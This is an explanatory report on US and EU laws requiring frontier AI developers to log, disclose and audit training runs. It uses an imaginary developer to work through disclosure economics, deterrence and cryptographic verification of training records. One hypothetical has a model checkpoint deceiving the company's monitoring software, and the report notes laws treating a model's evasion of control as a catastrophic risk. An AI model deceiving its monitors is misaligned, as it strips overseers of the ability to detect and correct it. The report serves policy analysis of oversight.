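# Mandatory Disclosure and Audit of AI Training Runs: Effects on Developers' Incentives

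## What must be recorded, disclosed and audited, and who sees it

Laws on the disclosure and audit of AI training runs require companies that build the most capable AI models to keep records of their work, to give some of that information to the public or a government, and in a few cases to let outsiders check it. California enacted the first such US state law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union has similar rules under its AI Act. A US federal bill and a voluntary accord at the White House came in 2026.

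Governments turned to disclosure and audit duties because AI companies hold most of the evidence about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind the Californian law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies gain some means of checking the claims. Such duties also change companies' incentives over what to test, what to record, how much to spend on safety and what to reveal. Because these companies compete closely, whatever one of them reveals may also reach the others.

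### What a training run is, and what records it leaves

An AI model is a file that holds a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computing process that sets those weights over weeks or months. Software shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this step over trillions of words. Further training follows, with fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software reinforces whatever earned a high score. A developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), repeats this process for each new model or version.

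Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and legislators have adopted the same measure. Suppose that an imaginary developer, Calder, carries out a ninety-day run on 50,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. Calder would pass the European law's threshold of 10^25 operations on the sixth day and the American laws' threshold of 10^26 on the fifty-eighth.

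A training run produces many records. Before it starts, engineers write down settings such as the model's size, what data it will see and in what proportions, and how strongly each error adjusts the weights. During the run, software records the error every few seconds and regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the current weights. Staff test some of the checkpoints and record the scores. They also message one another about odd results and whether they matter. A log is any record of this kind made while a developer trains or uses a model.

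Developers have their own reasons to keep many of these records, even without a law. For example, they save checkpoints because they could otherwise lose weeks of work when hardware fails. Other records, such as full transcripts of dangerous-capability tests or written notes on near misses, exist only if someone chooses to make them.

### Logging, disclosure and audit

On day 41, Calder's staff test a checkpoint and find that it can break into a practice computer network that the company's previous model could not enter.

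Logging means keeping that record. Calder stores the checkpoint, the test script, the transcript and the date, and doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. Disclosure means giving information to the public, or to a regulator in confidence. Calder would be making a public disclosure if it published a summary at release stating that the model crossed the company's internal warning level for hacking and that the company added safeguards. It would be making a confidential disclosure if it sent a state agency, under a promise of secrecy, a summary of the risks of using the model inside the company. In an audit, someone outside the company checks whether its claims are accurate and its safeguards are as described. Calder's auditor would ask for the day-41 transcript, rerun the test on the stored checkpoint, and check that the safeguards in the published summary are switched on.

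The auditor cannot rerun a test if Calder has deleted the checkpoint, and a regulator who receives a summary without the underlying log must rely on Calder's word. Yet American legislators have given logging the least attention. An earlier text of New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. California's law has no such clause. It requires developers to keep, for five years, anything they redact from their published documents, but it does not require them to keep training logs.

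### Who sees the information

The public and customers see what a developer publishes. They can buy from another company, refuse to work for the developer, or press a legislator or a newspaper to take an interest. They cannot impose fines, and the Illinois act expressly gives private persons no right to sue over a violation.

A regulator may see more than the public. In California the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Attorney General can sue for penalties, and both offices may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. A regulator can therefore use what it learns to punish a breach or to help write the next rule. It can also learn from developers' safety staff, since the state laws forbid retaliation against those who report a serious danger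 or a violation.

The auditor is likely to see the most, but it can do little alone beyond writing a report. Some auditors visit the developer, while others may be embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In Illinois, an auditor may read everything reasonably necessary for its task, but the developer may require it to read on the premises, restrict its notes and bind it to confidentiality.

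Rival developers have no legal right to any of this, but they read every published page with more skill than the public. They can use it to judge how far ahead a competitor is, copy a method or match a safeguard. Confidential material could also reach them through an auditor who later works for them, staff who change jobs, or official statistics. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal bill, puts roughly five companies in that bill's top tier. In a group that small, rivals may be able to identify a company even when its name is removed.

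### Capability, safety effort and method

What an observer can do with a log also depends on which of three things the log reveals.

The first kind of information is the model's capability, which includes the result on day 41, scores on standard tests, and any statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The second is safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power that a developer spends on making a model safe instead of more capable or earlier to market. If Calder halts its run for nine days to build safeguards against hacking, those nine days are safety effort. The third is method, which covers the mix of data, the settings, and the training technique that produced the jump in hacking skill. A competitor that learns Calder's method may be able to reproduce its score, not just compare its own model against it. Proprietary cost, the term for what a developer loses when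 disclosed information helps its rivals, differs a good deal across the three kinds.

American law mostly requires information on capability. A large developer in California must publish, at release, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also summarise the other steps it took under its own safety framework (a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk), which gives some information on effort. But neither the state laws nor the federal bill requires figures for that effort, such as the share of computing power, staff hours or days of delay. Methods stay largely hidden because developers may redact trade secrets. European law requires more disclosure of methods. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model and to publish a summary of the content they trained it on.

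Calder's files mix the three kinds of information, though they are distinct in principle. The day-41 transcript shows capability, the dates on the following entries show how long the company spent on a remedy, and the settings file stored beside the checkpoint reveals the method. An auditor who wants to verify safety effort will probably have to see all three.

### The rules in December 2026

Only two of the six most important instruments, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, have their main duties in force. The Governor of California (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 that he had signed SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by the research organisation METR for developers' staff, compares the European duties with California's and gives 1 January 2027 as the date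 New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York's act covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, and that it sets its threshold for catastrophe at 100 people, compared with California's 50. Those figures appear to predate the act's amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the amended act shares a core template with the California and Illinois laws, and Kodama and Chen also found it close to California's.

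The Illinois law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in early July 2026. The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as part of a larger draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It was still before lawmakers in mid-September, when CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported its audits without endorsing the whole bill. The bill lapses in early January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass it. The National Law Review describes the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September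 2026.

| Instrument and status | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | What the developer owes, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500M in yearly revenue | Starting to train, internal use, release, an incident | Public: safety framework, release report. State: internal-use risk summaries every three months, incidents within 15 days | $1M per violation | AGORA |
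| New York RAISE Act: takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to California | Close to California | As California, with a more detailed framework and incidents within 72 hours | $1M, then $3M | Kodama and Chen for duties |
| Illinois SB 315: takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit | Public: as California, plus a redacted audit report. State: company details, internal-use summaries, incidents within 72 hours, redacted audit report. Auditor: the materials it needs | $1M, then $3M | Illinois General Assembly |
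| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: in force, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Reaching the threshold, release, an incident | AI Office: notification, documentation, incidents within 2 to 15 days. Outside evaluators: access to the model. Public: summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher | Kodama and Chen; Articles 52, 53 and 101 of the Act |
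| FRONTIER Act: bill | Above 10^26 operations; higher tiers at $50M revenue plus $1B AI spending, and at $5B plus $10B, over 36 months | Development, internal use, release, an incident | Public: release report; in higher tiers also a framework and redacted audit report. Commerce Department: incidents within 72 hours, internal-use summaries. Licensed verifier (top tier): full access | $1M per violation per day | U.S. House of Representatives |
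| White House Accord: voluntary, signed September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Training and deployment | Outside auditor: a role in testing controls. Board committee: the audit findings. Public and regulator: nothing | None | National Law Review |

California's $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so it is unclear whether it deters violations. It also applies only to large developers, although smaller ones that train frontier models have some of the same duties.

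The state laws and the federal bill treat catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

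The definitions of a reportable incident matter more in practice, and they differ between the texts. In California and Illinois, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. A thief who copied Calder's weights and did nothing with them for a year would not trigger such a report. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for either event. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet the AI Act, treats theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report it.

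Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart in California or New York law to Illinois's annual audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets the act as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 before enacting it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of the bill required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

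The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the act, which covers the safety framework, the release reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. Incident reporting falls under section 15, outside the audit's formal scope. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that faithfully follows lax standards could pass. The FRONTIER Act would keep this sort of compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, add an examination of adequacy, which is much harder to certify. At least every six months, a licensed "independent verification organization" would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

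The two texts also differ in how much a regulator would see. In Illinois, passages of an auditor's report are redacted at the developer's demand before the report leaves the company. The state receives the redacted copy, and if it asks for access it still gets the report with redactions, although another clause covers the case in which it obtains an unredacted copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and officials who thought a redaction in the public version was too broad could have it reviewed within 30 days.

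Accounts conflict on whether California's SB 813 became law. One from 1 September 2026 reported that the bill had failed, but Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, dated 28 October, lists it among the year's new laws. The later account is more likely to be right, since bills often wait weeks for a governor's signature, but it comes from a campaign group that testified at hearings on the bill. According to the group, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for verifiers, and a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting an AI audit. Neither law, as the group describes it, requires a developer to hire an auditor.

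In Europe, the Code of Practice comes closest to an audit. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commit to having independent outside evaluators assess each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

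### Which duties reach the training run

Most of these obligations begin at release. Calder's ninety days show how much comes earlier.

From January 2027, a large developer in Illinois must have a current filing to develop a frontier model there, and the FRONTIER Act would apply the same rule nationally. The filing lists the company's owners, addresses and contact persons, but includes nothing about the run. In California, Calder becomes a "frontier developer" on the day it starts training if it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. From then on, it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and its safety staff have whistleblower protection, but it does not have to announce that the run has begun.

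Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing that it will. Calder plans a run about fifteen times that size, so it can know this, and the two weeks can begin, before the run starts. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so the Act requires little of a developer with no plans to release its model in Europe.

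Now suppose that on day 41 the checkpoint had also deceived Calder's monitoring software, outside any test. California counts such deception as a critical safety incident if it materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. However, the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and by day 41 Calder has used about 7 × 10^25. On a literal reading, Calder has no frontier model yet and so no incident to report. A court might well read the statute differently, because its definition of a developer depends on intended computing power.

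After day 90, Calder may keep the model to itself for months and use it to write the company's software. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that trained it, before or without public release. California requires a large developer's framework to cover extensive internal use. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of the resulting catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The public receives nothing at this stage, because the release report is due only when Calder makes the model available to third parties, which does not include lending it to an outside evaluator.

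The FRONTIER Act would reach furthest into this period. Its verifiers would examine internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its release on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House Accord also covers training, when it calls for companies to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

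The scope of the Illinois audit depends largely on what the developer has promised. The auditor may see whatever it reasonably needs to check compliance with section 10, and the core of section 10 is the developer's own framework. If Calder's framework commits it to a hacking test every two weeks during training, the auditor can ask for the transcript of each test, but it has much weaker grounds to ask what happened on day 41 if the framework mentions only one test before release.

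## Why developers withhold information when disclosure is voluntary

Much of Calder's ninety-day run falls outside any legal duty to disclose, so outsiders learn about it only if Calder chooses to publish. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove how good their product is will do so without a law, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, calls this well-known result unravelling. If it held in practice, a government mandate would be unnecessary.

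Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, buyers can see a score only if the developer publishes it, and buyers pay more for safer models. If all five stay silent, buyers can only assume that each model scores the average, 50, so the developer at 90 gains by publishing. The four that remain silent now average 40, so the developer at 70 publishes too. The average falls to 30, so the developer at 50 publishes, and then to 20, so the developer at 30 publishes. Buyers can then infer that the one developer still silent has a score of 10.

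The result depends on strong assumptions, and none of the four that matter most for AI fits a frontier developer well. These are that outsiders can verify what a developer claims, that disclosure is free, that the audience knows the developer has the information, and that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

### Claims that outsiders cannot verify

Unravelling starts only if the developer that scores 90 can prove its score. If the developer that scores 10 can also publish a 90, buyers learn nothing from the number and go back to assuming 50 for everyone.

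Once a frontier model is on sale, any customer can rerun a public coding test on it, but customers can't check what happened during training, how the model behaves inside the company, or how hard the staff tried to make it do something dangerous. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 AI companies and found that 12 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce them. Only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from training on the test questions.

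### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, a manager decides whether to release news that will move the firm's market price. The manager releases news above some threshold of quality and withholds the rest. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of slides on the paper, attributes this main result to the cost of disclosure.

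A simple version shows where the threshold comes from. Let developers' quality, t, range evenly from 0 to 100, and let buyers value each developer at the quality they expect of it. Disclosure reveals t but costs c, which leaves the developer with t − c. If everyone below the threshold stays silent, buyers value the silent developers at their average, which is half the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

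t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

With c = 15, the threshold is 30, so the worst 30 per cent hide and buyers value each of them at 15. A developer of quality 28 would be left with 13 if it disclosed, so it accepts 15 even though buyers underrate it. Buyers overrate a developer of quality 2 by 13 points. At c = 50 or more, nobody gains by disclosing. Unravelling stops early even though buyers correctly value the developers that hide as a group.

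For a frontier developer, c includes the proprietary cost of helping rivals, among other costs. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information more broadly, as anything whose disclosure lowers the present value of a firm's cash flows. Wan and colleagues point out that a developer that reports its model's risks may make it easier for injured customers to sue. Dranove and Jin cite work on sellers who withhold even high scores because they fear having to publish lower ones later.

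Disclosure may also hurt the whole industry. Dranove and Jin observe that cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer whose model deceives its monitors less often than rival models do could withhold information about deception for the same reason.

The simple version also leaves out that disclosure hurts some developers more than others. Suppose Calder's quality is 90, but it could prove this only by revealing a training method worth 80 points to it. Disclosure would leave it with 10, less than the 15 that buyers give a silent developer, so one of the safest developers would stay silent alongside the worst. Buyers who know that such cases exist have less reason to punish silence.

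High costs can also be an argument against a mandate. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when cost is the only reason for silence, requiring disclosure produces more of it than is best for society. In the example above, a mandate would make the bottom 30 per cent spend 15 points each to correct errors that cancel out across the group. But that calculation covers only buyers and sellers. A catastrophic failure would also harm people who never bought the model, and they would benefit if a regulator learned of the danger in time.

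### When nobody knows whether the developer has the information

In a 1985 paper, Dye kept disclosure free but let the audience doubt whether the firm had anything to disclose. Suppose that quality again ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and that three quarters of developers have tested for it. Of twelve typical developers, three have no result, and their quality averages 50. Of the nine that have a result, the three that scored below 33 stay silent, and their quality averages about 17. Buyers cannot tell the six silent developers apart, so they value each at the group's average, which is about 33. A developer that scored 30 therefore gains by staying silent, while one that scored 40 does better by publishing.

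Fewer developers can withhold poor results when more of them are known to have tested. If eight out of nine had tested, only those with results below 25 would withhold them.

Outsiders rarely know what a frontier developer has tested. On day 41, nobody outside Calder knows that the checkpoint exists or that the staff ran a hacking test on it. If the release report omits the test, readers cannot tell whether Calder concealed it or never ran it. Requiring developers to list their tests would therefore help even if they could keep the results private, because readers would then know which developers were withholding results.

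### How people interpret silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last assumption in a laboratory game where disclosure was free and lying impossible. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it to a receiver or sent nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling worked, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers who saw nothing would guess 1.

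Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess after silence, and on average those expectations were accurate. For example, a sender who holds a 2 and expects receivers to guess 2.5 after silence does better by hiding the number.

The excess trust appeared when players did not get repeated feedback. AI customers are probably in a similar position, since they seldom find out what a developer withheld. The game is weaker evidence about expert readers, such as a bank's procurement team or a government testing institute, who may be more suspicious. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence can mean.

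### What developers have published since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some of that help by showing which questions each company has left unanswered. It scores AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, that cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use after release. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), used public information that researchers gathered on ten companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used reports that 14 companies submitted themselves. The 2025 edition combined the two methods.

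| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

One passage of the 2025 edition gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta. The table follows its year-by-year comparison.

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies, including newcomers such as xAI, which received 14.

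Some of the decline in disclosure is real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta had previously stated how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the chip type and total hours of use, and it released no technical report. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Companies also became less willing to submit reports. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted did so, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

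Disclosure also increased in some areas. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, some for the first time. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, and it published an estimate that its model cost about $10 million to build.

Companies publish some types of information much more often than others. Twelve of the 13 published capability results, which help to sell a model. Only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. Just two, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing power the final training run used. Verrecchia's model would predict roughly this pattern, because disclosing capabilities attracts more customers and costs less than disclosing risks or methods.

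The companies' own explanations mostly concern competition. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that it wanted to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google gave more specific reasons for some of these. It argued that figures for computing power and model size, combined with a description of the architecture and training data, could give competitors an idea of its approach. It also cited the risk that attackers would use details of its data to poison that data, and the lack of a standard method for measuring environmental impact.

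These reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't test them, and a developer hiding something embarrassing could give the same ones. The security argument in particular has limits, since Anthropic and Google both cite security for withholding some information, yet disclosed enough about how they guard their weights to earn that point.

Stanford University's announcement of the results (2025) attributes current practice mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 supports this view, because IBM answered nearly every question and stayed in business. But IBM sells to businesses that want assurance about what they are buying, and its $10 million model is far from the frontier. The five large developers in the table all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about computing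 power for the models that probably used the most. This looks more like a shared incentive to withhold information than five separate preferences. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The Index measures how much a company publishes, so it cannot show whether the developers that disclose the least are also the least safe, as unravelling would lead a buyer to assume. A low score could reflect poor safety, high disclosure costs or a team too busy to fill in the form, which was one company's reason for declining to take part.

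### What a mandate adds

A mandate mainly helps readers who would otherwise have to guess what a developer's silence means. In the Verrecchia example, it would reveal the worst 30 per cent of results. If it also required developers to list the tests they had run, those with bad results could no longer pass as untested, as they can in Dye's example. Where the law requires confidential reports to a regulator, developers can disclose a risk without revealing it to customers and rivals, which lowers c, their loss from disclosure.

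The American laws will probably increase disclosure most among the developers that voluntarily disclose least about risk. Only four companies met the Index's standard for testing risks and reporting the results at release, and Google and Meta were not among them. California now requires large developers to publish a summary of such assessments. The laws will increase disclosure much less for training methods, which developers may redact as trade secrets, but Wan and colleagues expect the European summary of training data to raise scores in later editions of the Index.

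Requiring developers to publish a claim does not make it informative if nobody verifies it. If nobody can check Calder's hacking test, Calder can still publish a flattering result, or choose a test so easy that an honest result means little. A mandate could also leave readers worse informed. A sceptical buyer can treat silence as a warning when disclosure is voluntary, but once every developer must report, the weakest can file a report that looks much like the strongest developer's.

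California's ban on materially misleading statements gives developers a reason to be honest, as long as someone might discover the lie. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose still weigh the penalty for being caught against what they would lose by complying. If Calder reasons the same way, its honesty will depend on how likely someone is to discover a false report and how large the penalty would be.

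## When records, inspections and penalties change a developer's decision

Suppose that Calder's own safety framework calls for four weeks of work on safeguards after a result like the one on day 41, and that its managers consider skipping the work and releasing the model early. Let G be what Calder gains by skipping it. Let p be the detection probability, here the chance that someone discovers the breach, and let L be everything Calder loses if that happens. The threat of discovery deters Calder if

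p × L > G.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit the economist Gary Becker with stating it formally in 1968. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to companies that hold personal data. They comply when compliance costs less than the probability of detection multiplied by the total of the fine and their other losses.

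### What a developer stands to lose

L includes the fine and any other loss that depends on someone discovering the breach. People harmed by the model may sue, business customers may cancel their contracts, a government may ban the model from its market, and researchers may leave for a rival. If customers would leave after an accident whether or not they learned about the missing safeguards, that loss doesn't belong in L. It gives Calder a reason to be careful, but inspections don't strengthen that reason.

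Suppose Calder has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $3.08 billion every four weeks. If the delay puts a tenth of four weeks' revenue at risk, because some customers would sign with a rival in the meantime, G is about $308 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million, about 13 minutes of revenue, would not deter Calder even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.2 billion, which would deter Calder only if p exceeded 308/1,200, or about 26 per cent.

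The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the detection probability needed changes in proportion to it. The table shows that probability for other guesses, and how it changes if discovery also costs Calder $800 million in lawsuits and lost customers, also an invented figure.

| Share of four weeks' revenue at risk | Gain from skipping the safeguards | 3% fine alone | $1M fine plus $800M of other losses | 3% fine plus $800M of other losses |
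|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $154M | 13% | 19% | 8% |
| 10% | $308M | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| 25% | $769M | 64% | 96% | 38% |
| 50% | $1,538M | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 77% |

Under a law like California's, almost all of the deterrence comes from losses other than the fine. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would reach $308 million only if the breach lasted 308 days and the regulator imposed the penalty for each day.

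Several of the other assumptions make it easier for the regulator to deter Calder. The example assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine immediately. If the fine arrived three years later and Calder discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, $1.2 billion would count as only about $900 million in its decision, and p would have to exceed 34 per cent. The example also treats Calder as a single decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's release, and who may have left by the time of an investigation, has less to lose than the company.

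Fines for harm also give a party too little reason to take care when it could do more damage than it can pay for. Polinsky and Shavell show that the ideal fine equals the harm if the state always catches those who do harm, but nobody can pay more than they own. If a frontier developer's model contributed to a large catastrophe, the harm could exceed what the developer could pay. This is an argument for penalising a missing safeguard before any harm occurs, as the AI laws do. That approach makes the regulator's job harder, because Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state must know both what a precaution would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented to decide whether someone is at fault. For a training run, much of that information is in the developer's logs.

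### Why inspections need records

In theory, a regulator could make up for rare inspections with very large fines. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, restate Becker's argument for this. If the state raises the fine and cuts inspections so that the fine multiplied by the probability of inspection stays the same, people behave as before and the state spends less. Legislators have capped fines for AI, which limits this option, so a regulator that wants more deterrence has to raise that probability.

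*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of how repeated audits raise the chance of finding a fault. Each year an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls, and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault in any control it examines. The auditor therefore has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given fault in one audit, and about a 69 per cent chance over three. Both figures exceed Calder's 26 per cent.

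The three-year figure holds only if the auditor picks a new random sample of controls for each audit. If the auditor checks the same eight every time, the chance of finding the fault over three years stays at about 40 per cent, because the other twelve are never checked. The example also assumes that the fault persists. A faulty access control may last for years, but if a developer skips a four-week halt, those four weeks are over before the next yearly audit, and the auditor can learn of the omission only from a record.

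The detection probability, p, is therefore the chance that someone investigates multiplied by the chance that they can prove the breach. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance that an audit, a lawsuit or an employee's tip leads someone to investigate day 41 within five years. If they have only memories and stray messages to rely on, and the chance of proving the breach is one in five, p is 10 per cent and Calder skips the safeguards. If a reliable log raises the chance of proof to four in five, p rises to 40 per cent with the same number of inspections, and Calder applies the safeguards.

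### Making a log hard to rewrite

A log on Calder's own servers raises p much less if Calder can edit it. The usual remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the number, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. Calder can give a regulator the fingerprint without revealing the file. If Calder hands over the file two years later, the regulator can check that it is the original.

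Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system on this basis for checking whether large training runs comply with agreed rules. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then developed tests of whether a developer trained on the data it claims. Both papers assume a developer that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, which is the deterrence condition in other words. With later refinements, the procedure for Calder would look roughly like this:

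1. Before training, Calder computes a fingerprint of every item of training data and combines them, along with a random number of its own, into a seed. The seed fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If Calder later names different data, the seed changes and the new order no longer fits the saved checkpoints.
2. During the run, Calder saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends their fingerprints to the regulator. The training between one checkpoint and the next is a segment.
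3. Once the regulator holds the fingerprints for the whole run, an inspector draws segments at random.
4. For each of these, Calder supplies the starting checkpoint and the data. The inspector checks both against the fingerprints, repeats the training and compares the result with Calder's next checkpoint.
5. The inspector also checks that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the model Calder released.

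Without the fifth step, a developer could join pieces of two runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this "glue-ing" and recommends low-compute tests on every segment to catch it.

In the fourth step the inspector can't insist on an exact match. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that rounding and the order in which chips finish their work introduce tiny differences, which compound over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure end with different weights, so a mismatch between the fingerprints of the rerun and the original doesn't prove dishonesty. Over a short segment the differences stay small. The inspector can divide the distance between the rerun's final weights and Calder's checkpoint by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept the rerun if the ratio is below a set tolerance.

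Rerunning a segment takes a lot of computing power, so Choi and colleagues add tests that are light enough for an inspector to apply to every segment. They found that a language model fits text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. If Calder claims to have used certain documents in segment 60, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should fit those documents unusually well. On a sample of 1 per cent of the data, these tests use about 1.3 per cent of the computing power of the original run. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they detected spliced runs and invented checkpoints. They cannot detect text that a developer used but did not declare, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for. A rerun can reveal such text if the inspector picks the right segment.

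Calder would be reluctant to give anyone its weights and data. Shavit proposes using a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Calder loads the files there, the inspector's software reruns the segments, and only the verdict leaves the cluster. But the cluster must be able to reproduce Calder's training closely, which could be hard if Calder uses unusual or very costly hardware.

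### How many segments to rerun

If a share s of the segments is false and an inspector reruns k segments at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

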